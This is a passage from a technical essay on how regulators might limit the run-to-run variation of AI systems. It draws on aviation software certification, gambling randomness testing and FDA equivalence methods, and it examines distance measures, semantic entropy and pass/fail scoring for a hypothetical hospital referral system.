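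That last step accounts for most of the hospital's expense. To show that the referral system seriously misjudges fewer than one letter in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 letters without a serious error. If a doctor takes two minutes to check each score, that is 100 hours of work. Showing fewer than one in a million would take 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 years of full-time work. Scoring one letter 3 million times would not help, because the results would not show how the system scores other letters. A limit on the standard deviation of repeated scores takes much less work to check, since a computer can compare the scores with each other without a doctor judging which is right.

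### Prior evidence, redundancy and lower targets

One reply is that assessors rarely start from ignorance. Suppose evidence about the development process makes an assessor 90% sure that a program fails once in a billion hours, and leaves a 10% chance that it fails once in 100,000 hours. A thousand hours without failure raises the assessor's confidence in the lower rate only to 90.1%, because even the worse program would usually run that long without failing. After 100,000 hours without failure, that confidence reaches 96%.

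The tests in this example add some confidence, but most of it existed before testing, and nobody has established how much confidence a complete set of DO-178C documents deserves. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that an assessor who believes in extreme reliability after a short test must have believed in it almost as strongly beforehand. Developers of a language model can offer less evidence of the kind in DO-178C documents, because they cannot trace a requirement such as "treat sudden loss of vision as urgent" to particular parameters.

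Redundancy is another possible way around the argument. If three teams write separate versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority, the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. With a failure probability of $p$ for each version, and independent failures, that happens with probability

$$3p^2-2p^3$$

If three versions each failed once in a million runs, and their failures were independent, at least two would fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. Testing each version to one in a million is far easier than testing the whole system to three in a trillion.

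The calculation assumes that versions of a program fail independently, but programmers tend to make the same mistakes. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. More testing cannot easily confirm the assumption for very reliable systems, because joint failures could be a thousand times more common than independence implies and still not appear in a century of tests.

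The same problem arises if the hospital runs every letter three times and takes the middle score. If each run has an independent 2% chance of misjudging any letter, this reduces the error rate to about 0.12%. But if the system always misjudges the same 2% of letters, the rate stays at 2%. Measuring how much each letter's score varies between runs would help the hospital distinguish these two cases.

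The third reply is to ask for less, an option Butler and Finelli recognise but find unappealing for systems on which lives depend. Ashmore, who worked at Britain's defence research laboratory, is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and developers who do only what a standard requires may miss a chance to reduce risk.

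Ashmore's position seems right for most AI systems. A target of one in 1,000 would be far too lax for flight controls, but it might be adequate for the referral system if a doctor reads each letter before anyone acts on the score. Levy and Perl's framework for AI borrows from aviation, but a regulator can match targets to harm, as aviation does, without using aviation's numbers.

### Extending the rules to machine learning

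A standard based on tracing requirements to code is poorly suited to trained models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) notes that a model's performance depends heavily on its data and that written requirements may not fully describe its behaviour.

An international group has been writing a standard for such models since 2019. The standard has two names, ED-324 and ARP6983, because EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, is developing it with SAE International. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish in June 2026. In late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

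The August 2025 draft from SAE International and EUROCAE limits the first issue to models that learn from labelled examples and do not keep learning in use, and to functions no more critical than Level C. This would keep machine learning out of functions whose failure could be catastrophic, though the final text may differ. The working group plans a separate report for June 2027 on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

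The restriction to models that have stopped learning does not by itself rule out run-to-run variation, because the software can still sample from a frozen model's output probabilities. Language models would probably fall outside the draft anyway, because most of their training does not use labelled examples. A frozen model that recognises runways in photographs can be fully deterministic, although EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Such a model is hard to certify because nobody can predict from its requirements what it will output for a new photograph.

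EASA is working on rules as well as guidance. In November 2025, it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025), a second proposal was to follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's September 2026 summary of its work lists only the first.

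In June 2026, EASA also released a new draft of its guidance, the AI Concept Paper, for ten weeks of comments. The agency says the draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

In its September summary, EASA asks for evidence that a system performs reliably within its declared conditions of use, but gives no figure for how much repeated outputs may differ. It asks for more evidence when people rely more on the output, and a tool may need no formal qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. By that logic, the referral system would need less evidence if a doctor scored every letter separately than if the system booked appointments directly from its scores.

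The US has no settled method for certifying airborne AI systems either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on a three-year research project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify them with confidence.

### Certifying random numbers

Gambling regulators require variation because an online slot machine with predictable results would be useless. Britain's Gambling Commission requires results to be "acceptably random", meaning that statistical analysis can show with high confidence that they are random. The random number generator must also not repeat an earlier sequence of outputs. A US federal rule for certain electronic bingo games, reproduced by FindLaw, similarly forbids starting the generator in a way that repeats an earlier sequence. A system that used the same seed every time could satisfy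 the draft medicines annex's definition of determinism, but it would break both gambling rules.

Before a British operator releases a game, an approved laboratory examines it. Under the Gambling Commission's *Testing strategy for compliance with remote gambling and software technical standards*, the laboratory reads the random number generator's source code, looks for publicly known weaknesses and runs statistical tests on the output. *GLI-19* (2026), a draft standard from the private testing company Gaming Laboratories International, lists several suitable tests.

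The chi-square test compares how often each result appears with how often it should. Suppose a laboratory rolls a virtual die 600 times and gets 90, 110, 95, 105, 120 and 80 of the six faces. Each should appear about 100 times. The tester squares each difference, divides it by 100 and adds the results:

$$\chi^2=\frac{100+100+25+25+400+400}{100}=10.5$$

The total for a fair die exceeds 15.1 only 1% of the time, so this die passes at the 99% confidence level. If the laboratory rolled it 6,000 times and got the same percentages, the total would be 105 and the die would fail.

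The 99% level protects the supplier, because only one sound generator in a hundred fails by chance. It does not mean that a generator that passes is 99% certain to be fair. A tester who collects too little data will pass almost any generator, just as a significance test of two drugs with too few patients will rarely find a difference. Gaming Laboratories International therefore requires enough data to detect significant deviations "with high frequency".

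A die that always rolled 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 in order would show each number equally often, so laboratories also test whether each result is independent of earlier ones. Statistical tests cannot rule out every hidden pattern, which is one reason to read the code.

Reading the code can also establish limits that no test could. For example, a game might roll a virtual die by generating a whole number from 0 to 255, dividing it by six and using the remainder to choose a face. Because 256 is not a multiple of six, four of the faces each get 43 numbers and the other two get 42. The game can remove this bias by discarding the last four numbers. The US bingo rule allows a bias of at most one in 50 million from this kind of conversion. A tester would need more than two quadrillion flips of a virtual coin to detect a bias that small, but a programmer can calculate it from the code in minutes.

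Gambling also offers a way to make it harder to manipulate the replay of random outputs. In the "provably fair" games that Gaming Laboratories International covers, the operator chooses a secret seed and publishes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of it before the player bets. The player's device contributes a second seed. Afterwards, the operator reveals the secret seed, and the player can check it against the hash and recalculate the result.

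With recorded seeds, an inspector could replay the referral system's scores. If the supplier also committed to its seeds in this way before letters arrived, neither it nor the hospital could secretly try several seeds and keep the result it preferred.

### Checking the return to the player

A game with a fair generator can still be unfair if its code pays the wrong prizes, so regulators also look at the return to player, the share of the money staked that a game pays back as prizes. The designers calculate the theoretical return from the game's rules. Suppose a game pays 106.4 times the stake on one play in 112 and nothing on the rest. The theoretical return is 106.4 divided by 112, or 95%, and the standard deviation of the payout on one play is about 10 times the stake.

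The actual return will differ from 95% by chance. For $n$ independent plays at the same stake, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ stakes for each play, it should fall within this range of the theoretical value 95% of the time:

$$\pm\,1.96\times\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 10,000 plays, the tolerance is 1.96 × 10 / 100 = 0.196 stakes, or 19.6 percentage points. The game could return anything from 75.4% to 114.6% without raising an alarm. After a million plays, the tolerance is 2.0 points, so the range narrows to 93–97%.

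The Gambling Commission's *Live return to player performance monitoring of games of chance* (2021) bases the tolerance for a game's actual return on the game's standard deviation and the number of plays. In its example, a game has a theoretical return of 91.68% and a standard deviation of 5.6. After 400,000 plays, the tolerance is about 1.7 percentage points, so an actual return of 90.42% is acceptable.

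A result within the tolerance may be weak evidence that a game is working correctly. If a fault reduced the 95% game's return to 80%, a check after 10,000 plays would detect it only about a third of the time. A smaller fault that reduced the return to 93% would have about a 52% chance of detection after a million plays and a 98% chance after four million. The Gambling Commission warns operators against waiting for millions of plays, because a faulty game could run for an unreasonably long time. It suggests a daily check of the previous 30 days, perhaps alongside a check of a longer period with a tighter tolerance.

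At a 95% confidence level, a sound game will fall outside the range about once in 20 checks, so one alarm doesn't prove a fault. It leads to an investigation, and automatic shutdown would be harder to justify. Gaming Laboratories International advises against continuous statistical tests on hardware generators in most cases, because it sees no pass mark that would catch real failures without too many false alarms. A hospital that tested its referral system daily would also have to weigh missed failures against false alarms. Even at 99% confidence, independent daily tests of a sound system would produce three or four false alarms a year.

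Averages can hide faults in a game, as they can in the referral system. The Gambling Commission has seen errors that affected only the mobile version of a game, and recommends checking versions separately where they might differ. It also says that checking the return may not be feasible for jackpots because they are too rare and too large, and suggests looking at how often they occur and how much they pay.

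These rules put no upper limit on the variance of a game. A game with rare, large prizes gets a wider tolerance. Gaming Laboratories International sets a minimum theoretical return of 75%, unless the regulator specifies another figure, and its draft requires a warning to players if the odds of winning an advertised top prize are worse than one in 100 million. Otherwise, the designer chooses the distribution of prizes, and the regulator checks that the game follows it.

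### Knowing the intended distribution

Roulette has a known distribution of outcomes because the rules define it. On an American wheel with 38 pockets, each number should come up once in 38 spins on average, and Gaming Laboratories International requires a virtual wheel to have the same odds. If a tester runs enough spins and finds that 17 comes up once in 30, the tester can say that the game is wrong.

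A language model also has a probability distribution over its outputs, but that distribution results from training, and nobody has specified what it should be. Doctors disagree about the right urgency score for a letter. Thousands of wordings would be acceptable for the summary, and there is no reason why one should appear 3% of the time and another 4%.

A regulator could still borrow part of the gambling method by treating the approved version's behaviour as the intended distribution. Suppose the supplier files a record showing that letter B averaged 70 over 1,000 runs of version 3.1, with a standard deviation of 6. The hospital could run the letter another 1,000 times each month and investigate if the average moved by more than about 0.5 points. This tolerance is wider than the 0.37 that would apply if the 70 were exact, as a theoretical return is, because the 70 is estimated from a sample.

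That check would detect a change in the system even if the supplier did not announce it. It would miss the system's error on letter B, which the panel of doctors gave a 72, because that error was already there when the supplier filed its figures. A gambling laboratory would catch the equivalent error in a slot machine by working through the prize table.

The gambling rules for updates are also harder to apply to a language model. The Gambling Commission lets operators change the colour of a character's hat without outside testing, but requires a new test after any change that may affect fairness. One of its examples is a change that only made a game run faster, where the rules of the game stayed the same but the code that implements them was altered. In the referral system, a few extra words in the prompt could alter any score, and nobody can tell which ones by reading the new words.

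## Whether generated text and images have a variance that can be bounded

A regulator might want to limit variation in the referral system's written summaries as well as in its scores. A sceptic can argue that a limit on the summaries has no definite meaning.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has four steps:

1. A variance is an average of squared distances, so it requires numbers, or at least a way to measure the distance between two outputs.
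2. Texts and images have no single natural distance.
3. Reasonable distances rank systems differently, so a system can look steady by one measure and erratic by another.
4. A limit on the variance of "the output" is therefore undefined until someone chooses a distance or a scoring function.

Suppose a letter says that the patient takes 5 mg of the steroid prednisolone each day. The system might summarise this in any of these ways:

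- Summary 1: "The patient takes 5 mg of prednisolone daily."
- Summary 2: "Current medication: prednisolone, 5 mg once a day."
- Summary 3: "The patient takes 50 mg of prednisolone daily."

Summaries 1 and 2 mean the same thing, while summary 3 contains a tenfold error. *The Geometry of Creative Variability* (2025), a study of AI-written stories, measures differences in wording with the Jaccard distance:

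$$d(a,b)=1-\frac{\text{number of words in both texts}}{\text{number of words in either text}}$$

Summaries 1 and 2 have 3 words in common out of 13, so the distance between them is 0.77. Summaries 1 and 3 have 7 in common out of 9, so their distance is 0.22. The harmless difference is therefore more than three times as large as the dangerous one by this measure.

This can reverse the result of a test. Suppose a rewording system writes summary 1 on half its runs and summary 2 on the other half, while a misdosing system alternates equally between summaries 1 and 3. The average distance between two independent runs is 0.38 for the rewording system and 0.11 for the misdosing system. Under a limit of 0.2, the safe system would fail and the dangerous one would pass. If the tester measured the dose instead, the standard deviation would be zero for the rewording system and 22.5 mg for the misdosing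 system.

Images do consist of numbers, the brightness of each pixel, but here too a smaller measured difference can matter more than a larger one. Suppose an AI system sharpens X-rays of a million pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255. On one run, the whole image comes out 5 units brighter, which gives a mean squared difference of 25. On another, the system erases a possible tumour 20 pixels wide and 20 high that was 100 units brighter than its surroundings. That changes only 400 pixels, so the mean squared difference is 4. A doctor would barely notice the extra brightness but might miss a cancer because of the erased spot.

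### Fréchet variance

The lack of a number is easy to get round. The Fréchet variance, named after the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, extends variance to anything that has a distance. It is the smallest mean squared distance to a central point:

$$V=\min_{c}\ \mathrm{E}\left[d(Y,c)^2\right]$$

Here $Y$ is the output of a run and $c$ is any candidate centre. If the outputs are numbers and $d$ is the ordinary difference between them, the best centre is the mean and $V$ is the ordinary variance. For the five scores of letter A, the centre is 30 and $V$ is 4, as before.

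For the rewording system, with the Jaccard distance, the best centre is a text that contains summaries 1 and 2 one after the other. Each summary has 8 of that text's 13 different words, so each is 0.38 from the centre, and $V$ is 0.148. For the misdosing system, the centre is a text that gives both doses, and $V$ is 0.012. The formula works with any distance, even a bad one, so both figures are well defined even though the variance of the safe rewording system is about twelve times that of the dangerous misdosing system.

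A regulator would also have to specify which centres are allowed. If the centre must be something the system wrote, both variances double.

The sceptic is right that somebody has to choose a distance before a variance limit means anything, but this is true of numbers too. Suppose one letter is equally likely to score 2 or 4, and another 58 or 62. In points, the second letter's score varies twice as much as the first's. On a logarithmic scale, the first varies about ten times as much as the second. The FDA faced the same choice with blood levels and chose logarithms. Every variance limit depends on such a choice, and should be judged by whether there is a good reason for it.

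### Distances between embeddings

The obvious remedy for the prednisolone problem is to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, intended to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Testers usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), which studies how alike models' answers are in different languages, averages this similarity over all pairs of answers to a prompt. Subtracting each similarity from 1 gives an average distance:

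$$D=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\right)$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are the embeddings of $n$ runs.

$D$ is itself a variance. If the tester scales every embedding to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them is

$$\lVert u_i-u_j\rVert^2=2\left(1-\cos(z_i,z_j)\right)$$

so $D$ is half the average squared distance between two runs. For ordinary numbers, half the average squared difference between two independent values is the variance. The same holds for each coordinate of the embedding, so $D$ is the sum of the coordinates' sample variances. It estimates the Fréchet variance of the scaled embeddings, with the centre allowed to be anywhere in the space.

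A rule that "$D$ must not exceed 0.05" would therefore have a definite meaning, provided it named the embedding model. Whether $D$ would reflect differences that matter to a patient depends on that model, and the evidence on medical text is discouraging.

One weakness of embedding similarity is that it can score a phrase and its negation as nearly alike. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) tested three embedding models on phrases from medical reports. The similarity scores for "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" were 0.80, 0.87 and 0.96. For "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes", the same models gave 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97. The second model's score was much lower for the diabetes pair, while the other two models' scores barely changed.

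Embedding models also often miss differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the embedding of "Investor Alice owns a 20% stake" should be closer to the question than that of "Investor Alice owns a 5% stake". Across models and number formats, the right answer was closer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models scored 56%, against 51% for older types, and one of them reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8.

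This test suggests that the distance between the two answers' embeddings would be a poor measure of how serious the change from 5 mg to 50 mg was. It doesn't measure that distance directly, so it doesn't prove that an embedding would miss the change. Deng and colleagues make the same point with blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110, which differ greatly in risk but hardly at all in wording. Newer embedding models may handle numbers better, so a regulator would need to check.

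A language model asked to judge the similarity can miss important differences. In *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025), LLaMA 3.1 tended to give 8 or more out of 10 to pairs of reports that differed by one clinically important negation, such as "back muscle spasm" and "no back muscle spasm". LLaMA 3.1 is an old model, and a current one might well detect the negation. A rule that uses a model as the judge would therefore depend on the judge's version and prompt as well as the system's.

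### Whether reasonable distances disagree

One invented example does not show that disagreement between measures is common.

 

The choice of formula may matter little among measures based on embeddings. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared ways of having AI agents generate ideas together, using three measures based on embeddings and one based on wording. The three embedding measures ranked the arrangements in the same order apart from minor swaps. The wording measure did not necessarily match them, which the researchers expected, because new words need not express new ideas. However, measures that all start from embeddings can share the same weaknesses.

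The choice of embedding model seems to matter more. *QureRadEmbed* (2026) tested how well several metrics matched the number of clinically significant errors that people had found in radiology reports. It used Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they match. Six embedding models scored between 0.21 and 0.39, and GREEN, a metric designed for radiology reports, scored 0.45. The order of the embedding models also depended on the test. SapBERT was near the bottom on clinical errors, at 0.23, but had the highest correlation of the six with people's ratings of sentence similarity.

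Researchers have responded to this abundance in different ways. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) separates variety in sentence patterns, vocabulary and meaning, and compares texts on each feature of interest. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that there are "millions of embedding models to choose from". Because it holds that no single measure captures diversity, it uses a set of measures chosen in advance. That is sensible in research, where conflicting results can be reported together, but a regulator has to pass or fail the product. The rule must therefore specify beforehand which result counts if, for example, the rewording system fails on wording and passes on dose.

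A regulator could at least test a proposed distance measure before adopting it. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026) builds sequences of five datasets in which one component of diversity changes step by step, and checks whether each diversity measure orders them correctly. For referral summaries, a tester could prepare sets with steadily larger dose errors and see whether the measured variation rises.

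Passing such a test would be necessary but not sufficient. *QureRadEmbed* includes a similar test on 2,448 reports with graded amounts of corruption. On that test, the paper's own embedding model scored 0.74, the best result of any whole-report cosine measure, but two general or medical embedding models matched the counts of clinical errors better. The test would also have to include doctors' judgements of real errors.

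### Semantic entropy

Another answer to the sceptic is to stop measuring distances and count meanings. The tester runs the system several times, puts answers with the same meaning in one group, and calculates how widely the answers are spread among the groups. If a share $q_c$ of the answers falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c q_c\log_2 q_c$$

All the rewording system's summaries fall in one group, so its entropy is 0 bits. The misdosing system's summaries are split evenly between two groups, so its entropy is 1 bit. This measure correctly ranks the misdosing system as more variable.

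Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other. In one example, which resembles the dose problem, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, which differs by one letter.

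The experiments covered six models and five sets of questions, with ten answers to each question. A randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher semantic entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning and 50% for chance. Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current models, but researchers still use and correct the method.

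Grouping by meaning requires judgement too. In one case, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer as unreliable. Long texts are harder still to group, because two biographies may mention different facts without contradicting each other. To handle this, Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions back to the model.

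A referral summary would need the same treatment. If the system includes each of five true but optional details in a random half of its summaries, there are 32 possible combinations. The entropy of the whole summary is then 5 bits, even though no two summaries contradict each other.

Semantic entropy also treats all differences in meaning as equally large. A system that alternates between 5 mg and 6 mg has the same entropy as one that alternates between 5 mg and 50 mg. Semantic entropy also gives little weight to rare errors. If one system writes 50 mg once in 100 runs, its entropy is 0.08 bits. If another correctly adds the date when treatment began to half its summaries, its entropy is 1 bit. Under a limit of 0.5 bits, the dangerous system would pass and the harmless one would fail, as happened with the Jaccard distance.

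### Measures that depend on the number of runs

The semantic entropy of $N$ runs cannot exceed $\log_2 N$, which it reaches when every answer has a different meaning. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives the maximum for five runs as 2.32 bits. If a regulator set a limit of 2.5 bits and let suppliers test with five runs, every system would pass.

Below that maximum, the usual estimate still tends to be too low, because a small sample misses some meanings. The system that writes 50 mg once in 100 runs has a 90% chance of never writing it in ten runs, and its measured entropy would then be zero. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of this bias on five models. The researchers compared estimates from ten answers with the entropy of 100 answers, weighted by the models' own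 probabilities, which they treated as the true value.

Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of those groups contain only one answer, a simple estimate of the total number of meanings is

$$\hat S=\frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

Suppose ten summaries fall into groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Then $\hat S$ is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2) = 5, which suggests that one meaning has yet to appear. The formula divides by zero when every answer is different, so McCabe and colleagues combined it with another estimate. On a set of biomedical questions, the correction reduced the mean squared error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

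McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, developed a further correction and tested it on 72 simulated distributions. It had the lowest average error of the methods they compared when there were more categories than samples. They also note that no entropy estimator is unbiased in general, and that methods with little bias may vary a lot from sample to sample. The direction of the bias matters most to a regulator, because an estimate that is too low leads to false acceptance.

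Limiting the chance that two runs differ in meaning would avoid the bias. In the example with groups of 6, 2, 1 and 1, 29 of the 45 pairs of summaries differ, or 64%. The share of pairs that differ is an accurate estimate of that chance on average for any sample of two or more independent runs, although a small sample still leaves it uncertain.

Measures of wording can have a similar fault. One common measure pools all the answers and divides the number of distinct word sequences by the total number. Suppose a system writes summary 1 every time. One run contains 8 different words out of 8, a ratio of 1, and ten runs contain 8 out of 80, a ratio of 0.1, although the system behaves identically in both cases. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* had 50 answers from each model and only about three from people, so it compared pairs of answers to keep the difference in sample size from looking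 like a difference in variety.

### FDA's method for complex particle-size profiles

Drug regulators have also had to compare outputs that a single number cannot describe. Cyclosporine eye drops, which treat dry eye, contain oil droplets of many sizes, mostly between about 30 and 300 nanometres (nm). Measuring the droplets gives a profile that shows the share at each size.

FDA ordinarily reduces such a profile to two figures. D50 is the median size, and SPAN describes the width of the profile:

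$$\text{SPAN}=\frac{D_{90}-D_{10}}{D_{50}}$$

where 10% of the material is at or below the size $D_{10}$ and 90% is at or below $D_{90}$. In guidance on nepafenac, another eye medicine, FDA (2014) applies population bioequivalence to these figures. A presentation by FDA warns that they may not suit a profile with several peaks.

Suppose the brand-name product has 20% of its droplets at 50 nm, 60% at 100 nm and 20% at 200 nm, and a generic has 40%, 20% and 40% at the same sizes. Both have a D50 of 100 nm and a SPAN of 1.5, but the generic's share of 200 nm droplets is twice as large.

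The earth mover's distance detects the difference. It treats each profile as a pile of earth and calculates the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved multiplied by how far it moves. Here, 20% of the droplets must move from 100 to 50 nm and another 20% from 100 to 200 nm:

$$0.2\times 50+0.2\times 100=30\ \text{nm}$$

The 2022 draft of FDA's statistical guidance describes how to use this distance in an equivalence test:

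1. Average the profiles of all the reference samples to get the reference centre.
2. Calculate the earth mover's distance from each reference sample to that centre.
3. Calculate the distance from each sample of the generic to the same centre.
4. Compare the two sets of distances with an equivalence test, such as population bioequivalence.

Like the Fréchet variance, these steps measure spread by distances to a central point. They show that a regulator can set an equivalence rule for something more complicated than a number.

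But the method discards the direction of each difference. Suppose half the reference samples contain only 90 nm droplets and the other half only 110 nm droplets. Every reference sample is then 10 nm from the centre of 100 nm. If every sample of the generic contains only 110 nm droplets, each is also 10 nm from that centre. The two sets of distances match exactly, so the generic would pass even though its droplets are 10 nm larger on average. A separate test of the average would detect this.

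It is unclear whether FDA kept the method in the final guidance of May 2026. The notice announcing the guidance mentions population bioequivalence and laboratory tests of drug release, permeation and abuse deterrence, but not the earth mover's distance. It also does not list the method's removal among the changes from the draft. FDA had separately recommended the method for cyclosporine eye drops, and it approved the first US generic version of the drops in February 2022.

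### Why particle size has a natural distance and meaning does not

The earth mover's distance between two profiles depends on the distances between individual particles. *Gillespie-based simulation and inference for non-Markovian stochastic reaction networks*, which uses the method to compare simulated reaction times, notes that the result has the properties of a true distance if the underlying distances do. For droplets, the underlying distance is the difference in size. Every laboratory agrees that 100 nm and 150 nm differ by 50 nm. The difference matters physically because droplet size affects how the drug is released, and blinking may expel larger droplets from the eye.

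*A Distribution-Based Metric for Quantifying Dispersibility in Dry Powder Inhalers* also uses the earth mover's distance for its physical interpretation, but to describe differences, without a formal statistical test. Even for particles, participants in the FDA workshop reported in *Mastering particle size analysis* considered graphs and expert judgement indispensable, though they agreed that the distance can supplement a visual comparison of profiles.

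There is no comparable standard for the distance between two summaries. Doctors might agree that changing 5 mg to 50 mg is worse than changing "daily" to "once a day". They would find it harder to say whether the dose error is three times or thirty times as bad as leaving out an allergy, and the answer would depend on the drug and the patient. A tester would need answers to such questions before calculating an earth mover's distance between two systems' summaries.

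Some parts of a summary have natural distances, such as a dose in milligrams or the duration of symptoms in days or weeks. A tester can extract these values and limit their variation directly, although the extraction software may make its own mistakes. For the rest of the summary, the regulator has to choose a scoring function, the simplest being pass or fail.

A measure can miss rare failures even when it uses a natural distance. The earth mover's distance, for example, works on urgency scores and is measured in points. The system that scores an urgent letter 64 or 76 is 6 points away from one that always scores it 70. The system that scores it 70 in 99% of runs and 10 in the other 1% is only 0.6 points away, because just 1% of its scores have to move.

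### When the variance is infinite

Only some numerical measures of an output have a usable variance. The variance of a score between 0 and 100 cannot exceed 2,500, which it reaches when half the runs score 0 and half score 100. The embedding distance $D$ is also bounded, because cosine similarity is. But a regulator might prefer to limit the harm that errors cause, and a financial loss has no obvious maximum.

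Suppose three quarters of the referral system's errors cost the hospital £1,000 each, three sixteenths cost £2,000, three sixty-fourths cost £4,000, and so on. Each time the loss doubles, it becomes four times rarer. With the loss $L$ in thousands of pounds,

$$\mathrm{E}[L]=\frac34+\frac38+\frac3{16}+\dots=1.5$$

$$\mathrm{E}[L^2]=\frac34+\frac34+\frac34+\dots=\infty$$

The average loss is £1,500, but the average squared loss is infinite because every level of loss adds the same amount to it. The variance is therefore infinite too. A supplier could still report the variance of a sample, which is always finite, but that figure would tend to rise as the hospital collected more data.

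One objection is that real losses have a ceiling, since no hospital can lose more than it and its insurers can pay. The variance is then finite but depends on the ceiling. In this example, the standard deviation is £2,500 with a ceiling of about £1 million and £3,700 with a ceiling of about £1 billion. A sample of 1,000 errors has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including a loss of £1 million, so the data would rarely show which standard deviation was right.

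A tail limit avoids this difficulty. The regulator could require that no more than one error in 10,000 cost over £100,000. In the example, the true rate is about one in 16,000, so the system complies, however large the losses above £100,000 are. Demonstrating compliance would take tens of thousands of recorded errors, but the limit at least applies to a quantity that exists. A loss of £200,000 counts the same as one of £200 million, so a regulator worried about disasters might need a second, stricter limit at a higher amount.

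### Dull output and the value of variety

A system would have no variation by any of these measures if it summarised every letter as "Patient referred for specialist assessment" or always wrote 50 mg. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy does not catch consistent errors like the second. Regulators who limit variation therefore need separate requirements for accuracy and content.

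A limit on variation alone could make summaries worse. Every detail in a summary can vary from run to run, so a supplier can reduce the measured variation by leaving details out. If the system gets the dose wrong once in 100 runs, the easiest way to comply may be to stop mentioning doses.

Other uses call for variety. Someone who asks for ten story ideas does not want the same idea ten times, and an image generator should not draw the same face every time a user asks for a doctor. Researchers who study these uses treat similarity as the fault. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* measures similarity both within one model and between different models. Similarity between models matters if, for example, students at many schools use different models and all receive the same few essay ideas. Measuring run-to-run variation would not detect this, because each model's output might vary a good deal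 while drawing on the same ideas as the others.

A regulator could set a minimum level of variety for such products, but it would face the same choice of measure. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tried rewarding a model during training for using word sequences that appeared in none of its other answers. The model got fewer first answers right on competition mathematics than one trained without a diversity reward. A minimum based on wording would also be easy to meet without offering the user anything new. The rewording system, whose summaries all say the same thing, would do well on it.

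## Pass-or-fail scoring and success over repeated runs

The simplest scoring function marks each run pass or fail. For the referral system, a score might pass if it is within 10 points of the score given by a panel of doctors, and a summary might pass if every dose in it is correct. Scoring this way counts rare errors that an average would hide. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article on risk management in banks, gives an example in which 19 of 20 generated reports read well and one omits a required counterparty.

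A system's score depends heavily on how strict the scoring rule is. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, on filling in audit spreadsheets. Claude Opus 5.5 met 96% of the marking criteria on average, but met all of them on only 69% of runs.

Pass-or-fail marks also hide differences among failures. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran 50 clinical tasks, such as ordering a test, five times each on two small open-weight models. At temperature 0.7, the larger model placed at least one order on 43 of the tasks, and its orders differed between runs on all 43. On 22 of those tasks, every run failed. Larger models may well vary less, but pass-or-fail marks would hide their variation in the same way.

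### The variance of a pass or a fail

Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, and suppose that one letter passes with probability $p$. The average result is $p$. Squaring 1 or 0 changes nothing, so the average squared result is also $p$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{E}[Y^2]-(\mathrm{E}[Y])^2=p-p^2=p(1-p)$$

The variance therefore depends only on $p$. If a regulator requires a letter to pass at least 90% of the time, the variance cannot exceed 0.09. Adding a variance bound of 0.05 would only raise the required pass rate to 94.7%, which the regulator could have specified directly.

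The pass rate determines the variance of pass-or-fail scores, so a variance limit adds nothing to a minimum pass rate. On its own, it also accepts systems that consistently fail, since a system that always fails has a variance of zero. A limit of 0.09 accepts any letter that passes at least 90% of the time, but also any that passes at most 10% of the time.

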